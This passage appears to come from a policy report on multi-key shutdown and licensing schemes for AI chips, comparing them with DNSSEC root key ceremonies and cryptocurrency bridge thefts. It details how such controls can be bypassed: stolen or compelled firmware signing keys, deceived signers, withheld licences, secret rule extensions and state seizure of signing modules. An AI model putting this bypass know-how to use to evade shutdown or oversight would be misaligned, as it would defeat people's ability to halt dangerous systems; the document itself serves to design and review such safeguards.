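Steps 3 and 4 take the longest. They also matter most, because a holder that completes the other four steps correctly can still sign a wrongful shutdown command if someone has deceived it about the facts.

With separate signatures, the holders don't have to meet. Each can sign in its own capital and send the signature to whoever assembles the command.

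### Delivering a command and confirming its effect

Anyone can deliver a signed command but not alter it, so the holders can send it by several routes at once, including through the data centre's owner. Finding out whether the chips obeyed is harder than delivering the command.

A guarantee processor could return a signed receipt with the command's serial number. Petrie's main security block stores no secrets, so it has no private key to sign one. With that design, the holders would have to look for other evidence, such as a fall in the data centre's power use or an inspector's report.

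ICANN faced a version of this problem when it replaced the root key, a process called a rollover. A resolver that doesn't have the new public key rejects valid answers once the new key is in use. ICANN planned its first rollover for October 2017 but postponed it for a year because of confusing signals about whether resolvers were ready (ICANN, *The Recent KSK Rollover Summary and Next Steps*, 2018).

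IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* gives the timetable for the second rollover, which is under way. IANA generated the new key in April 2024 and published it in January 2025 in a key set signed with the old key. Many resolvers adopt a new key automatically after seeing it for 30 days. By July 2026, according to ICANN, more than 95% of the resolvers that send reports had adopted this one. The new key took over on October 11, 2026. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, relays ICANN's announcement that the switch went as planned, though ICANN was looking into reports of some affected systems. IANA plans to revoke the old key on January 11, 2027, and remove it in March.

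A 95% result is good for a public service, but if 95% of a million chips confirmed a stop order, the other 50,000 would be five times the 10,000 that Petrie's design aims to keep out of unauthorized use. ICANN's figure also leaves out resolvers that don't report. Resolver operators generally want the change to work, whereas the chips that didn't confirm a stop order would include any whose owners were evading it.

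IANA also prepares for a change of plan. At its latest ceremony, on November 12, it made four sets of signatures for early 2027. The file names in IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 63* (2026) show that one set is for moving to the next phase of the rollover, one is for staying in the current phase and two are for backing out. Chip holders could similarly sign a cancellation when they sign a stop order, so they wouldn't have to assemble again to correct a mistake. They would need to guard the cancellation, since anyone who obtained it could undo a justified stop.

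### Rehearsals, and two ceremonies that went wrong

Root key ceremonies happen often enough that the staff stay in practice. IANA also makes the seven holders of backup shares prove every year that they still have their shares. A stop order might be needed once in ten years, so its signers would need drills. They could sign a command whose action field reads "test", which the chips would acknowledge without stopping. This would show whether the holders can be found, whether their modules still work and how many chips respond. Actually halting a few chips in a drill would also test the gate.

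Even regular practice doesn't prevent surprises. On February 11, 2020, the day before a ceremony in California, staff went to replace the lock on a safe and couldn't open it because the bolt didn't move, even though the lock accepted the combination. *Root KSK Management in 2020* (Davies, 2020) describes about 20 hours of drilling over two days, which set off the lock's defences against drilling. One worry was that the officers might have to fly home before the safe was open. The ceremony took place four days late, but the delay did no harm because the signatures were for April to June, which was still more than six weeks away.

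The pandemic forced larger changes to the next ceremony, on April 23. Four officers sent their credentials to four ICANN staff members in Los Angeles and took part by video. Only seven people were in the room, according to ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* (2020). IANA moved the ceremony from Virginia to California and made enough signatures for nine months instead of three, to avoid meeting again that year. It released them three months at a time.

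ICANN's board had approved the contingency plans a week earlier, in the resolution *Contingency Plans for Key Signing Key Ceremony*. On the day, ICANN and its affiliate had physical control of everything needed to use the key. The outside officers could watch and object, but they couldn't have withheld their cards. Davies notes that even before the pandemic, the buildings' design allowed for disaster operations with fewer officers than the usual minimum, and that staff had drilled open the boxes of two officers who resigned.

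That was a sensible way to keep the internet's signatures valid, but a chip scheme with the same fallback would let one organization act alone once it declared an emergency. If each state kept its own signing key at home, nobody could replace a missing signature by drilling open a box, but recovery would also be harder. Davies calls the worldwide dispersal of holders "basically your worst enemy" in an emergency like the pandemic.

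### Where the comparison with chips fails

Root key officers watch for departures from the ceremony's script while ICANN staff do the signing, as a current officer explains in APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025). The officers don't decide anything comparable to a shutdown. Everyone present wants the ceremony to succeed, whereas a stop order would harm somebody, perhaps one of the holders, and the holders might disagree about the evidence. The smooth record since 2010 is good evidence that several outsiders can help run a key for years, but hardly evidence that rival governments could agree on when to use one.

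The same officer points out that both buildings are in the United States, whose government could keep foreign officers out. Chip holders would want their modules in different countries.

IANA says it could hold an emergency ceremony with as little as 48 hours' notice, which may be too slow to stop an AI system that is already doing damage.

Finally, the internet can work without the root zone's signing key. In 2020, Davies and colleagues considered going back to an unsigned root zone as a last resort. Resolvers would have lost protection against forged answers, but people could still have looked up names. A chip scheme whose holders can't sign has no equally harmless fallback, whether it uses licences or stop orders.

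### Two billion licences a day

People can check a rare stop order field by field. They can't do this for licences, even with far fewer than the 10,000 security blocks per chip assumed so far. Petrie's own estimate uses 1,000 blocks, which for a million chips and two licences per block per day gives:

1,000 × 1,000,000 × 2 = 2,000,000,000 licences a day

That is about 23,000 licences a second, around the clock. If a person could approve one licence per second, a single holder would need about 69,000 people working eight-hour shifts every day, and three holders would need more than 200,000. These people would also have nothing to evaluate, because each request is a random number.

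A person can judge whether a particular data centre should keep running for another week, and machines then have to turn that judgment into licences. The holders can arrange this in two ways.

In automated co-signing, every holder runs its own signing servers. The holder's officials set a list of approved chips and usage limits, and each server signs any request that fits them. Under a 3-of-5 rule, the holders would make a total of 6 billion signatures a day, or about 14,000 a second each if all five shared the work equally. Assuming a hardware security module could make 5,000 signatures a second, each holder would need three, plus spares.

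The threshold still applies to every licence. If three of the five holders decide that a data centre is dangerous, they take it off their lists, and it stops when its current licences run out. But the signing keys have to stay online all the time, whereas the modules that hold the root key never connect to a network. Every holder can also learn from its server which chips are requesting licences, which a company or rival state may not want to reveal. And if the holders all run the same software, one flaw could expose all five keys.

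With delegation, the holders jointly sign a short-lived certificate that lets another key issue licences. The certificate might allow the delegate to license a million listed chips for seven days, with no licence lasting more than 12 hours. Three holders sign once a week and can keep their own keys offline. The delegate signs the licences, and needs at least 14 million a week to keep every chip licensed.

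DNSSEC uses this arrangement. The root key signs only a small set of keys, including a working key that Verisign uses to sign everything else in the root zone. No signature from the root key may last longer than 21 days, but Verisign receives a quarter's worth at once, in nine overlapping portions. The holders of a chip key should hand over one portion at a time, because a delegate with three months of certificates could use each as its start date arrived, even if the holders had changed their minds.

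A short-lived delegation works only if the chip can tell when the delegate's certificate has expired. Petrie's security blocks have no clock, so if a thief stole the delegate's key, they would accept the expired certificate for as long as the blocks lasted. Enforcing the expiry therefore requires a guarantee processor or some other trustworthy source of time.

### What power the delegate gains

Until its certificate expires, the delegate can do alone what otherwise takes several holders. It can cause a wrongful shutdown by refusing to issue licences, or prevent a needed shutdown by continuing to issue them after the holders have changed their minds. In the example, a dangerous data centre could run for seven and a half days after the holders signed the certificate, because the delegate could issue a final 12-hour licence at the end of its seven-day delegation.

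The chip could run much longer if it lets licences accumulate. A corrupt delegate could issue hundreds in a row on the last day, and the chip would have months of use stored as long as nobody switched it off. The block should therefore store no more than one licence's worth.

The chip could also accept licences signed directly by three holders, so that they can license owners whom the delegate has cut off. The delegate's key should not be able to sign stop orders or change rules. The delegate could also publish a log of every licence it signs. A second delegate would protect owners if the first refused them, but either one could then keep a dangerous project running.

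Automated co-signing looks better where the holders are rivals, because they would otherwise have to agree on whom to trust with this power. Producing fourteen thousand signatures a second is a manageable engineering problem, and the number falls much further if the blocks can check one digest covering a whole data centre's requests. Delegation makes more sense within a single country or alliance, or for groups of chips too small to support a dangerous project.

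### A quorum to change the quorum

Key holders leave under any arrangement. According to IANA's list, only four of the 21 people who took up DNSSEC posts in 2010 still hold them. States in a chip agreement may also collapse, withdraw or lose control of a key, and other states may want to join.

Dalrymple wants the rules for updating policies to be updatable too, so that a scheme could begin with one country and become multilateral without new hardware. He calls for "a quorum to change the quorum", meaning that the chip accepts new holders or a new threshold only if enough of the current holders sign the change. In DNSSEC, by contrast, a policy committee of the organization that operates the key approves changes to the rules, and the crypto officers have no vote. If a chip scheme copied that, the committee would have more power than the holders.

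Replacing a key holder or changing a signature threshold should take at least as many signatures as the command that requires the most. Suppose a stop order takes four of five signatures, but replacing a holder takes only three. Three holders who want a wrongful shutdown can get around the four-signature rule by replacing the other two with allies, then signing with all five keys. If three signatures can also change a threshold, they can instead lower the one for stop orders to three.

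Changing the rules should sometimes take more signatures than a stop order. If a stop order takes two of five signatures, blocking one normally takes four refusals. But if two signatures could also change the rules, two holders could raise the stop threshold to five, and either of them could then block every order. When a stop order takes k of n signatures, a rule change should therefore take at least k signatures, so that a group too small to order a stop can't lower the threshold, and at least n − k + 1, so that a group too small to block a stop can't raise it. For stop orders that take two, three or four of five signatures, this gives minimums of four, three and four.

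Aarne and Petrie suggest that a licence from any one major state could keep a chip running. With five states, the formula would then require all five to approve a change to the keys. If four were enough, they could delete the fifth state's key and withhold their own licences, halting the chips that the suggestion is supposed to protect. But if all five must approve, a state whose key has been stolen, or whose government has become hostile, can veto its own removal.

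A scheme that needs four of five signatures for changes lets the other four remove a bad holder, but it also allows a slower takeover. Four holders could expel the fifth and admit an ally of three of them, and those three could then use the ally's signature to expel the fourth. Chips could make this harder by accepting only one replacement every few months, which would give the fourth holder time to notice.

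Replacing a holder would go roughly as follows:

1. The new holder creates a key in front of the others and signs a test message to prove that it has the private half.
2. The current holders check and sign a new table of holders, with a higher version number than the old one.
3. Chips receive the table and confirm that they have installed it.
4. The old holder destroys its key in front of witnesses, as IANA does with retired security modules.

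During step 3, some chips will have the new table and others the old one. DNSSEC handles this by letting resolvers trust both the old and new root keys for a time. If a chip also trusts both the old and new holders' keys, it should count them as one seat, because otherwise those two holders could supply two of the three signatures for a stop order.

Chips that never receive the new table are more dangerous, because former holders could still command them. The holders can attach the table to the next licence and have the guarantee processor install it before allowing any more use. An isolated chip would then stop working unless it installed the new table. The holders would have to use resharing for hardwired security blocks, which can't accept a new table.

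Dalrymple also wants updates to be able to restrict future policies irreversibly. The holders could use this to promise that no later group will lower the stop threshold below three, which might persuade a cautious state to join. Because the limit would be permanent, they should set it only after the scheme has been through a few replacements and they know how often keys and holders go missing.

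## Checking whether one actor could still take control

A 3-of-5 rule requires three valid signatures, but one actor might get all three in a single break-in or find a way to control the chip without them. A reviewer should therefore work out how many independent parties would have to cooperate for each way of stopping the chips or keeping them running, and treat the lowest number as the scheme's actual threshold.

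One actor could collect enough keys, replace the code that checks the signatures, or force the key holders to sign. It could also remove its own chips from the scheme and then withhold its signature from everyone else's chips.

### Thefts from systems with several keys

Cryptocurrency companies have the most experience of defending multi-key control against attack. Many keep funds in accounts that pay out only when several keys have signed. Thieves often target "bridges", services that lock up assets on one blockchain (a shared ledger that many computers maintain) and issue copies on another. *Lessons Not Learned* (Ahmadvand, Dobaczewski and Bouzerand, 2026) lists 72 bridge incidents between June 2021 and July 2026, with reported losses of $3.52 billion. In 11 of them, the attacker took enough signers' keys to approve a release, and the bridges lost about $1.1 billion.

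The Ronin bridge, which served the online game Axie Infinity, required signatures from five of nine holders to move money. Sky Mavis, the company behind the game, ran four of the nine signing computers, so it needed only one more signature to move the money alone. On March 23, 2022, an attacker withdrew assets worth about $615 million, by the estimate in *Bridging the Cybersecurity Gap Between Web2 and Web3* (2026). Ronin's *Back to Building* reports that in November 2021, when the game had too many users for its servers, a separate organization called Axie DAO let Sky Mavis sign some transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission. The attacker tricked a Sky Mavis employee, got into the company's systems, and used the leftover permission to obtain Axie DAO's signature as the fifth.

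Sky Mavis noticed the theft six days later, after a user couldn't make a withdrawal. According to Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022), the company had set the threshold at five because some of the nine computers fell behind or got stuck. It then raised the threshold to eight, which made theft harder but meant that any two holders could block a withdrawal.

Harmony, another bridge operator, lost about $100 million that June. Kharif and Shukla (2022), in *Hackers just stole $100 million in crypto from Harmony’s Horizon bridge*, quote the head of a security firm as saying that two of four signers had to approve a transfer. *SoK* (2025), a review of bridge hacks, gives the rule as two of five. According to a company statement quoted by Security Affairs, Harmony had encrypted each key twice and ensured that no single machine could read more than one. But Harmony stored all the keys itself, and the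 attacker decrypted several.

At a third bridge, Multichain, one person could supply all the required signatures, even though the holders were nominally separate. *SoK* (2024), a review of bridge designs, reports that all of Multichain's signing computers ran from the chief executive's account with one cloud provider. Because Multichain used threshold signatures, its public key looked the same as it would have with independent holders.

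### Signers who approve the wrong thing

On February 21, 2025, thieves took $1.46 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit without stealing any signer's key. Bybit's signers reviewed transactions on a web page run by a company called Safe. According to Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, the attackers broke into a Safe developer's computer and altered the page so that it displayed a routine transfer while the signers' devices received a different transaction. The signers approved it without checking the full details on those devices. They had authorized new code to control the wallet, with three valid signatures according to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*. According to NCC Group's *In-depth technical analysis of the Bybit hack*, the altered page worked normally except when Bybit was about to move funds from this wallet. A test with another wallet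 would therefore probably have found nothing wrong.

Drift, a trading platform, lost about $280 million to an attacker on April 1, 2026. Any two of the five members of its "Security Council" could together change how the platform worked. The security firm BlockSec found that the attacker had used phishing or misleading requests to get two members to sign administrative changes in advance, then kept the signatures for later use. Transactions on Solana, the blockchain that Drift uses, normally expire after about 90 seconds, but Blockaid's *285M Gone* explains that the attacker used an optional feature that removes this limit. Four Pillars reports that Drift changed the council's membership on March 27, while the attacker was still preparing, but the attacker regained access to signers on the new council. The new council had no waiting period between approving a change and putting it into effect.

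Signers can also read a command correctly but be wrong about the facts behind it. KelpDAO's bridge released funds when a single verifier confirmed that a matching event had happened on another blockchain. In April 2026 an attacker corrupted the data feed the verifier relied on, and the bridge lost $292 million. Ahmadvand and colleagues count seven incidents in which signers approved a forged event.

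The thefts differ in how much an extra signature would have helped:

| Theft | Signatures required | Reported loss | How the attacker got them | Would one more have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ronin, 2022 | 5 of 9 | $615 million | Reached four keys at one company, which could also obtain a fifth signature | Probably, if it came from another organization |
| Harmony, 2022 | 2 of 4 or 2 of 5 | $100 million | Decrypted keys that one company stored | Only if the attacker couldn't decrypt a third |
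| Bybit, 2025 | 3 | $1.46 billion | Showed the signers a false transaction | Probably not, if the extra signer used the same page |
| Drift, 2026 | 2 of 5 | $280 million | Induced two members to sign in advance | Perhaps, since the attacker would have had to deceive a third |
| KelpDAO, 2026 | 1 | $292 million | Corrupted the verifier's data | Yes, if the second verifier had its own data |

### Testing whether the holders are independent

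A reviewer can check for these weaknesses using a table with one row per key holder. The columns should record who can instruct the signers, who supplies their key devices and software, where the devices are, who provides the evidence they rely on, and who else may use their signature. The limits on political control apply to every column, so no name should appear in k rows or n − k + 1 rows. At Ronin, Sky Mavis would have appeared in five rows of the last column.

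Ahmadvand and colleagues use a similar test for blockchain bridges, checking whether signers share an organization, an infrastructure account, an upstream provider or the software that reads the other blockchain. They score the signers on the worst of the four, and give the lowest score to any bridge that needs approval from only half its signers or fewer. Of the 29 incidents they blame on how a bridge was set up rather than on faulty code, 21 involved a weakness that anyone could have seen on the blockchain beforehand. That is a good reason to publish a chip scheme's holders, thresholds and standing permissions. The other eight involved weaknesses off the blockchain that only an inspection would have found.

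The remedy depends on what the table shows. If one company stores several keys, the holders should move them to different custodians. If one holder has let another sign on its behalf, that permission should expire automatically. If every holder reads commands on the same screen or gets its evidence from the same agency, requiring more signatures adds little protection, and the holders need a second source for that information.

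Drift's attacker could wait because the signatures stayed valid. Putting an expiry date in each stop order would not fully solve this, since an attacker who drafts the order also chooses the date. A chip scheme could instead copy Solana's normal practice, where each transaction must refer to a recent ledger entry. The holders could jointly generate a random number every week and send it to the chips, which would then accept only stop orders containing the latest number. Nobody could prepare an order for use a month later, because nobody would know that week's number in advance.

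### How far the comparison extends to states

Some of these attackers worked for a state. The FBI attributed the Ronin and Bybit thefts to Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group, and The Record's *FBI* reports the same finding for Harmony. *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with 280 million from Solana* (Garcia, 2026) reports that industry experts also suspected North Korea of the Drift theft. National governments would probably guard keys better than a game company does, but the keys to the world's AI chips would also attract more capable attackers.

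The lesson about nominal independence applies most directly, because five ministries in one government are much like five signing computers in one company. The lesson about false evidence also applies, because several allied governments might base their decisions on the same intercepted message or satellite image.

Copied chip keys would be harder to detect than stolen money, which leaves a gap in the accounts. Even with that gap, Sky Mavis took six days to notice the theft. A government that had copied three chip keys could keep them for years and first use them in a crisis. But the key holders could cancel a wrongful stop order, whereas most stolen cryptocurrency is never recovered.

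Bridges can also limit their losses in a way that is hard to reproduce with chips. Ahmadvand and colleagues modelled what would have happened if each bridge had capped how much could leave it. With an allowance of $1 million that refills at $1 million a day, and defenders who halt all withdrawals after an hour, an attacker gets about $1.04 million, even at Ronin. This works because every withdrawal passes through code that keeps a running total. Each AI chip checks commands by itself, with no count of how many others have stopped. The nearest equivalent for chips is Petrie's suggestion of separate keys for each batch.

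These cases don't show how often multi-key control fails, because the catalogue lists attacks and leaves out the bridges and wallets that were never robbed.

### Replacing the code that checks the signatures

In Petrie's firmware design, the chip's firmware contains the regulator's public key, and the chip maker's signature on that firmware stops an owner from changing it. Petrie warns that someone who stole the maker's signing key, or an employee persuaded to help, could make modified firmware look legitimate. Even if a treaty required four of five governments to sign every licence, the maker alone could bypass that requirement by using its signing key to release firmware that trusts five different keys or runs without a licence.

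Someone who controls the firmware signing key could use it to sign firmware that skips the licence check, which would keep dangerous chips running, or firmware that cuts the clock speed, which could stop harmless ones. The owner usually has to install an update first, but owners routinely install updates from their chip maker.

Firmware keys can leak. In 2023 a ransomware group stole files from the Taiwanese computer maker MSI and later published them. The security firm Binarly found firmware-signing keys for 57 MSI products in the files, along with keys for 116 products that use Intel's Boot Guard, which checks a computer's firmware as it starts. Boot Guard relies on a fingerprint of the maker's key stored in fuses that can be written only once, so MSI could not replace that key on machines it had already sold. In 2024 Binarly reported that manufacturers had shipped hundreds of models with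 a test key that its supplier had labelled "DO NOT TRUST". Somebody had already posted the key's private half in a public code repository.

Nvidia has also had signing credentials stolen. Hackers who broke into the company in 2022 published two of its certificates for signing Windows drivers, which are separate from the keys that sign GPU firmware. Criminals used the certificates to make malware look like Nvidia software. Both had expired, but Windows still accepted drivers signed with them.

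Bridges have the same weakness when one person can replace their code. Ahmadvand and colleagues attribute ten incidents and $176 million in losses to the theft or misuse of administrators' keys. At one project, DIMO, a single account could install new code without delay, and the attacker drained the funds 24 seconds after installing it. In four of the seven cases with known timing, the theft came less than an hour after a change of code, owner or signers.

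A reviewer can look for this kind of bypass by listing every way to stop a chip, including the ones that nobody calls a stop order. For an imaginary chip with a guarantee processor, the list might look like this:

| Way of stopping the chip | Who has to agree |
|---|---|
| Stop order | Any 3 of 5 holders |
| New table of holders | Any 4 of 5 holders |
| New firmware for the guarantee processor | The chip maker |
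| New firmware for the AI chip itself | The chip maker, and the owner who installs it |
| Factory repair mode | A technician with the maker's service key |

The treaty would describe this as a 3-of-5 scheme, but the chip maker could stop chips on its own. A second list, of ways to keep a chip running after a valid stop order, would probably include the same weak points.

For this reason, changes to the guarantee processor's firmware need at least as many holders' signatures as any command that the new firmware could imitate or disable. New firmware can change the table of holders, so the example needs four signatures, the same number as replacing a holder. Updates could also require the maker's signature to confirm that they won't damage the chip, but the maker could then block updates that the holders want. The holders also need to know what they are signing. Ahmadvand and colleagues give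 their top score for software signing only if the source code is public, anyone can compile it into an identical file, and the running system can prove which version it has loaded.

Petrie notes that if one signed firmware release has a flaw, the owner of a chip that has not yet been updated past that release can keep exploiting the flaw indefinitely. The chip therefore needs a counter that only goes up, which it uses to reject earlier versions.

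A waiting period would give people time to object to a bad update. Ahmadvand and colleagues give their best score to a delay of at least 48 hours that nobody can bypass, though they acknowledge that the exact figure is a judgment. Some blockchain bridges advertise a delay but let an administrator skip it, so a reviewer should check for exceptions before considering how long the delay is.

Petrie's later design hardwires the public keys, which avoids the problem of swapped keys and so protects the key holders' ability to withhold licences. Owners are still exposed to the maker, whose ordinary firmware sets the chip's speed and power.

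Someone could also build a bypass into the chip itself. Ansari considers this a more serious threat from states than physical attacks on finished chips, because tampering with chips one at a time is slow, while a backdoor added during design or manufacturing affects a whole production run. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs could each supply a guarantee processor, with the device locking if the two disagree. A hidden flaw in one processor would then not be enough to let forbidden work run. But this arrangement doesn't prevent secret shutdown, because either bloc could stop the device by making its own processor disagree.

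### Orders, seizures and secret compulsion

A government may be able to get signatures without stealing keys. It can direct its own officials, and it may be able to compel companies that hold keys. If an American regulator, chip maker and cloud company hold three of five keys, the US government may control enough of them to order a shutdown or block one.

The reviewer should count the keys each government could control, once under ordinary law and once under emergency powers. A company that could normally challenge an order in court before obeying it might have to obey first in an emergency. A regulator that is independent in peacetime might come under a minister's direction during a war.

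The US government has already tried to force a company to sign software. In February 2016, a judge ordered Apple to write software to help the FBI get into a dead gunman's iPhone, which would accept the software only with Apple's signature. Apple fought the order, and the FBI dropped the case the next month after finding another way in. No appeals court decided whether the government could have forced Apple to comply. A similar order to a chip maker would legally compel it to carry out the firmware bypass, and might not involve the other key holders.

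A company in Britain or China might be unable to warn the other key holders that the government had taken control of its signature. Britain's Investigatory Powers Act forbids companies to reveal that they have received certain orders to change their systems. The public learned of one such order, to Apple, in early 2025 because somebody told the press. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations and citizens to assist intelligence work and to keep what they know of it secret.

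Separate signatures would at least show which key had signed. Chips could also be designed to reject any licence or firmware update that does not appear in a public log, with copies in several countries. A government could still compel a signature, but it couldn't keep the resulting licence or update secret. The other key holders could then ask why a company in one country had suddenly approved a new data centre there.

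A state that seizes a hardware security module may not be able to sign with it without the staff and their credentials, but it can easily unplug it. Force is therefore better at preventing signatures than at producing them. If three of five modules are in one country, that country can block every 3-of-5 stop order by cutting off access to those modules. If the chips instead need 3-of-5 licences to keep running, the same action would eventually halt them.

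The check should also cover backups. If five states each kept a signing device at home and a spare in the same neutral country, that country could seize all five spares. Multichain, whose system was supposed to have many independent signers, had an extreme version of this problem. In July 2023 the company announced that Chinese police had taken its chief executive away in May and confiscated his computers, phones and hardware wallets. The rest of the team then lost access to the signing computers, which disabled the system.

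States can reduce this risk by keeping their own modules and backups on their own territory. A company or international body could divide its key between offices in two countries, so that neither host could seize the complete key by raiding one office. Dividing the key would slow signing, and it wouldn't help if the two hosts are allies and want the same thing.

### When one state escapes the rules

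Even if nobody steals a key or coerces a key holder, a state could gain control by bypassing the restrictions on its own chips and then using its normal right to refuse a signature. Aarne and Petrie think the possibility of this one-sided failure might lead many important states to reject a scheme altogether.

In the basic design, firmware expires after a set period, such as three months, and a guarantee processor locks its chip unless the owner installs a new version. Suppose five states must all sign each new version, and the current one expires on March 31. State A secretly frees its own chips from the lock in January, then refuses to sign in March. On April 1 the other four states' chips lock while A's keep running, even though every signature check has worked as intended.

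As a remedy, Aarne and Petrie propose letting a smaller group extend the life of the old firmware. If any three of the five can do so, A's refusal no longer stops the others. They are still at a disadvantage, because they have to follow the old rules and A doesn't. A can veto any new version, so they can't loosen the rules to catch up or repair a flaw that A might exploit on their chips. If replacing an approver also takes all five signatures, they can't remove A either.

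A reviewer should therefore imagine that each major state in turn has escaped the controls, and check whether the others could keep their chips running, repair them and change the rules without it. An extension would only keep the chips running. Letting four of the five members approve repairs and expel the fifth would solve the other two problems, but it would remove the veto that persuaded some states to join.

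Approvers could also misuse extensions. They might all agree to a stricter ruleset, and then a few of them could secretly extend the old one for their own data centres. If a single signature is enough, any state can do this alone. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each approver keep its key in a device that numbers everything it signs and will not approve two conflicting versions, though they leave the details to further research.

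They also offer a simple model of when a state would want to cheat. Two rival powers each value keeping the agreement at 1. Winning an AI race is worth W to either of them, and losing it, or suffering a catastrophe, is worth nothing. If d is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and p is the chance that the first to cheat wins when it doesn't, then cheating pays when:

W × (1 − d) × p > 1

With W at 1.5 and d at 10%, cheating is worth more than keeping the agreement only if p is above 74%. Suppose the cheater could also switch off its rival's chips by withholding signatures, and this raised p to 95%. Cheating would then be worth 1.28, compared with 1 for keeping the agreement. If an extension kept the rival's chips running and p fell to 65%, cheating would be worth only 0.88. Both values of p are invented, and the result depends heavily on W. If winning were worth 2, cheating would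 be the better choice once p passed 56%.

Aarne and Petrie use this model to argue that an agreement based only on verification would probably be more stable than one that builds restrictions into the chips. If one side breaks a verification agreement, the other can drop its own limits at once, but if the chips enforce the limits, the other side first has to work out how to remove them, which gives the cheater a longer lead. This is a serious objection to rivals sharing shutdown authority, and requiring more signatures doesn't resolve it.

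The warning signs would appear outside the signing system. A data centre might use more electricity than its licensed chips would need, or a state might report many chips lost in transit. A state might also delay installing a new ruleset until everyone else had done so, which would leave it briefly free to break the new rules. Inspections and proof of which firmware each chip is running would help with the chips that inspectors can find.

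### Nvidia's case against kill switches

Nvidia has argued that chips should not have a shutdown mechanism at all, whoever controls it. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the company over alleged security risks in its H20 chip, while some lawmakers in Washington wanted chips that could report their location. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, replied on the company's blog on August 5 that its chips had no kill switches or backdoors and shouldn't have any. He argued that a permanent control the owner can't turn off would be a single point of failure that hackers and hostile governments would try to exploit. He distinguished this from features that find or wipe a lost phone, which are software the owner chooses to use.

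Nvidia had a commercial interest in saying so, since Chinese customers were unlikely to buy chips that Washington could switch off. Even so, the security argument contains two claims that need separate answers.

A shutdown switch is a single point of failure if one key controls it, and requiring several signatures reduces that danger. In the earlier example with five independent holders, requiring three signatures instead of one cut the risk of capture from 41% to under 1%. Nvidia's own firmware key is also a single point of failure for the chips that trust it, although owners decide when to install an update. Requiring several holders to approve firmware changes could leave owners less exposed to one stolen key than they are now.

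The claim that the mechanism is itself a vulnerability is harder to answer, because requiring more signatures doesn't fix a flaw in the chip. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the gate or the code that checks signatures has a flaw that lets an attacker stop chips without a valid signature. In the example, this raises the total risk to 44% with one required signature, 5.8% with three and 5.0% with all five. Beyond three signatures, almost all the remaining risk comes from the flaw, and only better engineering can reduce it.

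Bridges provide plenty of evidence for this. Wormhole lost more than $300 million in February 2022 even though no signer's key was compromised. A bug in the code that checked signatures let the attacker create tokens without valid signatures. Ahmadvand and colleagues studied 72 incidents and found that code bugs caused 43 of them and 55% of the total losses. Since 2023, however, failures in how bridges were set up have caused 88% of the losses.

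Reber's post also cited the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the US government announced in 1993, with a built-in way for investigators to recover the key to a conversation. NIST held one part of each chip's recovery key, a Treasury office held the other, and investigators needed both. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that users could defeat the recovery system even though the key was split. They could forge the data that investigators relied on, because the chip protected it with a checksum of only 16 bits. Both offices also answered to the same president, so custody was less divided than it looked.

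If chips need licences to run, an attacker can stop them by keeping the licences from reaching the data centre. This requires neither a key nor a flaw in the circuit, and no choice of threshold can prevent it.

Supporters of on-chip controls accept part of Nvidia's case. One of Petrie's security requirements is that nobody can use the blocks to stop legitimate work. CNAS argues that operating licences need no secret monitoring or insecure back doors, but it recommends that the US government introduce the controls in stages and pay outsiders to find flaws, starting with a public prize for breaking the security features on today's AI chips. A shutdown gate should be tested the same way, on chips that no hospital or power company depends on, and the attackers should try to stop the chips as well as free them from the gate's control.

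## Planning for disagreement, refusal and lost keys

When too few signatures arrive, the chip has no way to determine the cause. A key holder may have refused to sign, lost its key or lost its network connection. Ansari lists how to handle an unresponsive signatory as an open question about multiparty control. Letting holders send signed objections wouldn't reliably distinguish refusal from the other causes, because the chip's owner controls which messages reach the chip and could block the objections. The designer therefore has to decide in advance how the chip will respond to missing signatures, whatever the cause.

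### Rules that expire

In Aarne and Petrie's basic design, every approver must sign each new ruleset. Each ruleset expires, perhaps after three months, and the chip locks if its owner hasn't installed the next one by then. Without this deadline, an owner who disliked a new restriction could keep using the old ruleset indefinitely.

Each update sets its own lifetime. Aarne and Petrie suggest about a month for the earliest versions, so that engineers can repair bugs quickly, and longer once the firmware is stable. Lifetimes might have to shrink again if AI changed so fast that the rules needed frequent revision. But shorter lifetimes also give an approver more chances to negotiate by withholding its signature, with 12 a year for monthly updates compared with four for quarterly ones.

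If the approvers can't agree on the next update, every chip under the agreement locks unless a smaller group extends the current rules. The size of that group determines who gains from a deadlock.

### A dispute among three blocs

Suppose blocs A, B and C must all sign a new ruleset, and the current one expires on June 30. A and B want to reduce the maximum size of training runs. C has the most advanced AI companies and won't agree.

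If one signature is enough for an extension, C can extend the old rules alone. The chips would lock only if all three blocs refused to sign, so no single bloc can pressure the others by threatening a lockout. But C can extend the old rules again every three months and indefinitely block the lower limit A and B want, however good their evidence is.

If an extension requires two signatures, C has to persuade A or B. They can both refuse and tell C to accept the lower limit or see every chip lock. Their own chips would lock too, so the threat is more convincing if they depend less on AI than C does. They could also use it to demand money or technology. Aarne and Petrie note that some people might welcome this leverage if it led to safer development or a fairer distribution of AI's benefits.

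If all three must sign, any one of them can lock the chips by refusing. A could hold out for the lower limit and C for a higher one. An extension also needs all three signatures, so it helps only if blocs that can't agree on a new ruleset can agree to wait.

Extensions can also be abused after the blocs agree. Suppose C gives in and all three sign the lower limit. If one signature can extend the old rules, C can secretly sign an extension for one of its data centres and keep training there under the old limit, because the chips can't detect that a newer ruleset exists. C needs an accomplice if extensions take two signatures, and can't do it without A and B knowing if they take three.

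| Signatures needed for an extension | Who can lock all the chips by refusing | Who can secretly extend the old rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | All three blocs together | Any one bloc |
| 2 of 3 | Any two blocs | Any two blocs |
| 3 of 3 | Any one bloc | Nobody, since every bloc must sign |

If e of n approvers must sign an extension, any n − e + 1 can lock the chips by refusing to sign, and any e can extend the rules in secret. The two numbers add up to n + 1, so raising one lowers the other, as with stop orders. With seven approvers and a majority rule, it would take four approvers to do either, but a larger group would find it harder to agree on new rules.

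### Detecting a secret extension

A guarantee processor can prove which firmware it is running by signing a statement with a private key that never leaves the device. C could use this to show A and B that a data centre has the new rules. The proof is of little use unless the chip also rejects earlier versions (rollback protection), because otherwise C could install the new version, prove it, and then reinstall the old one.

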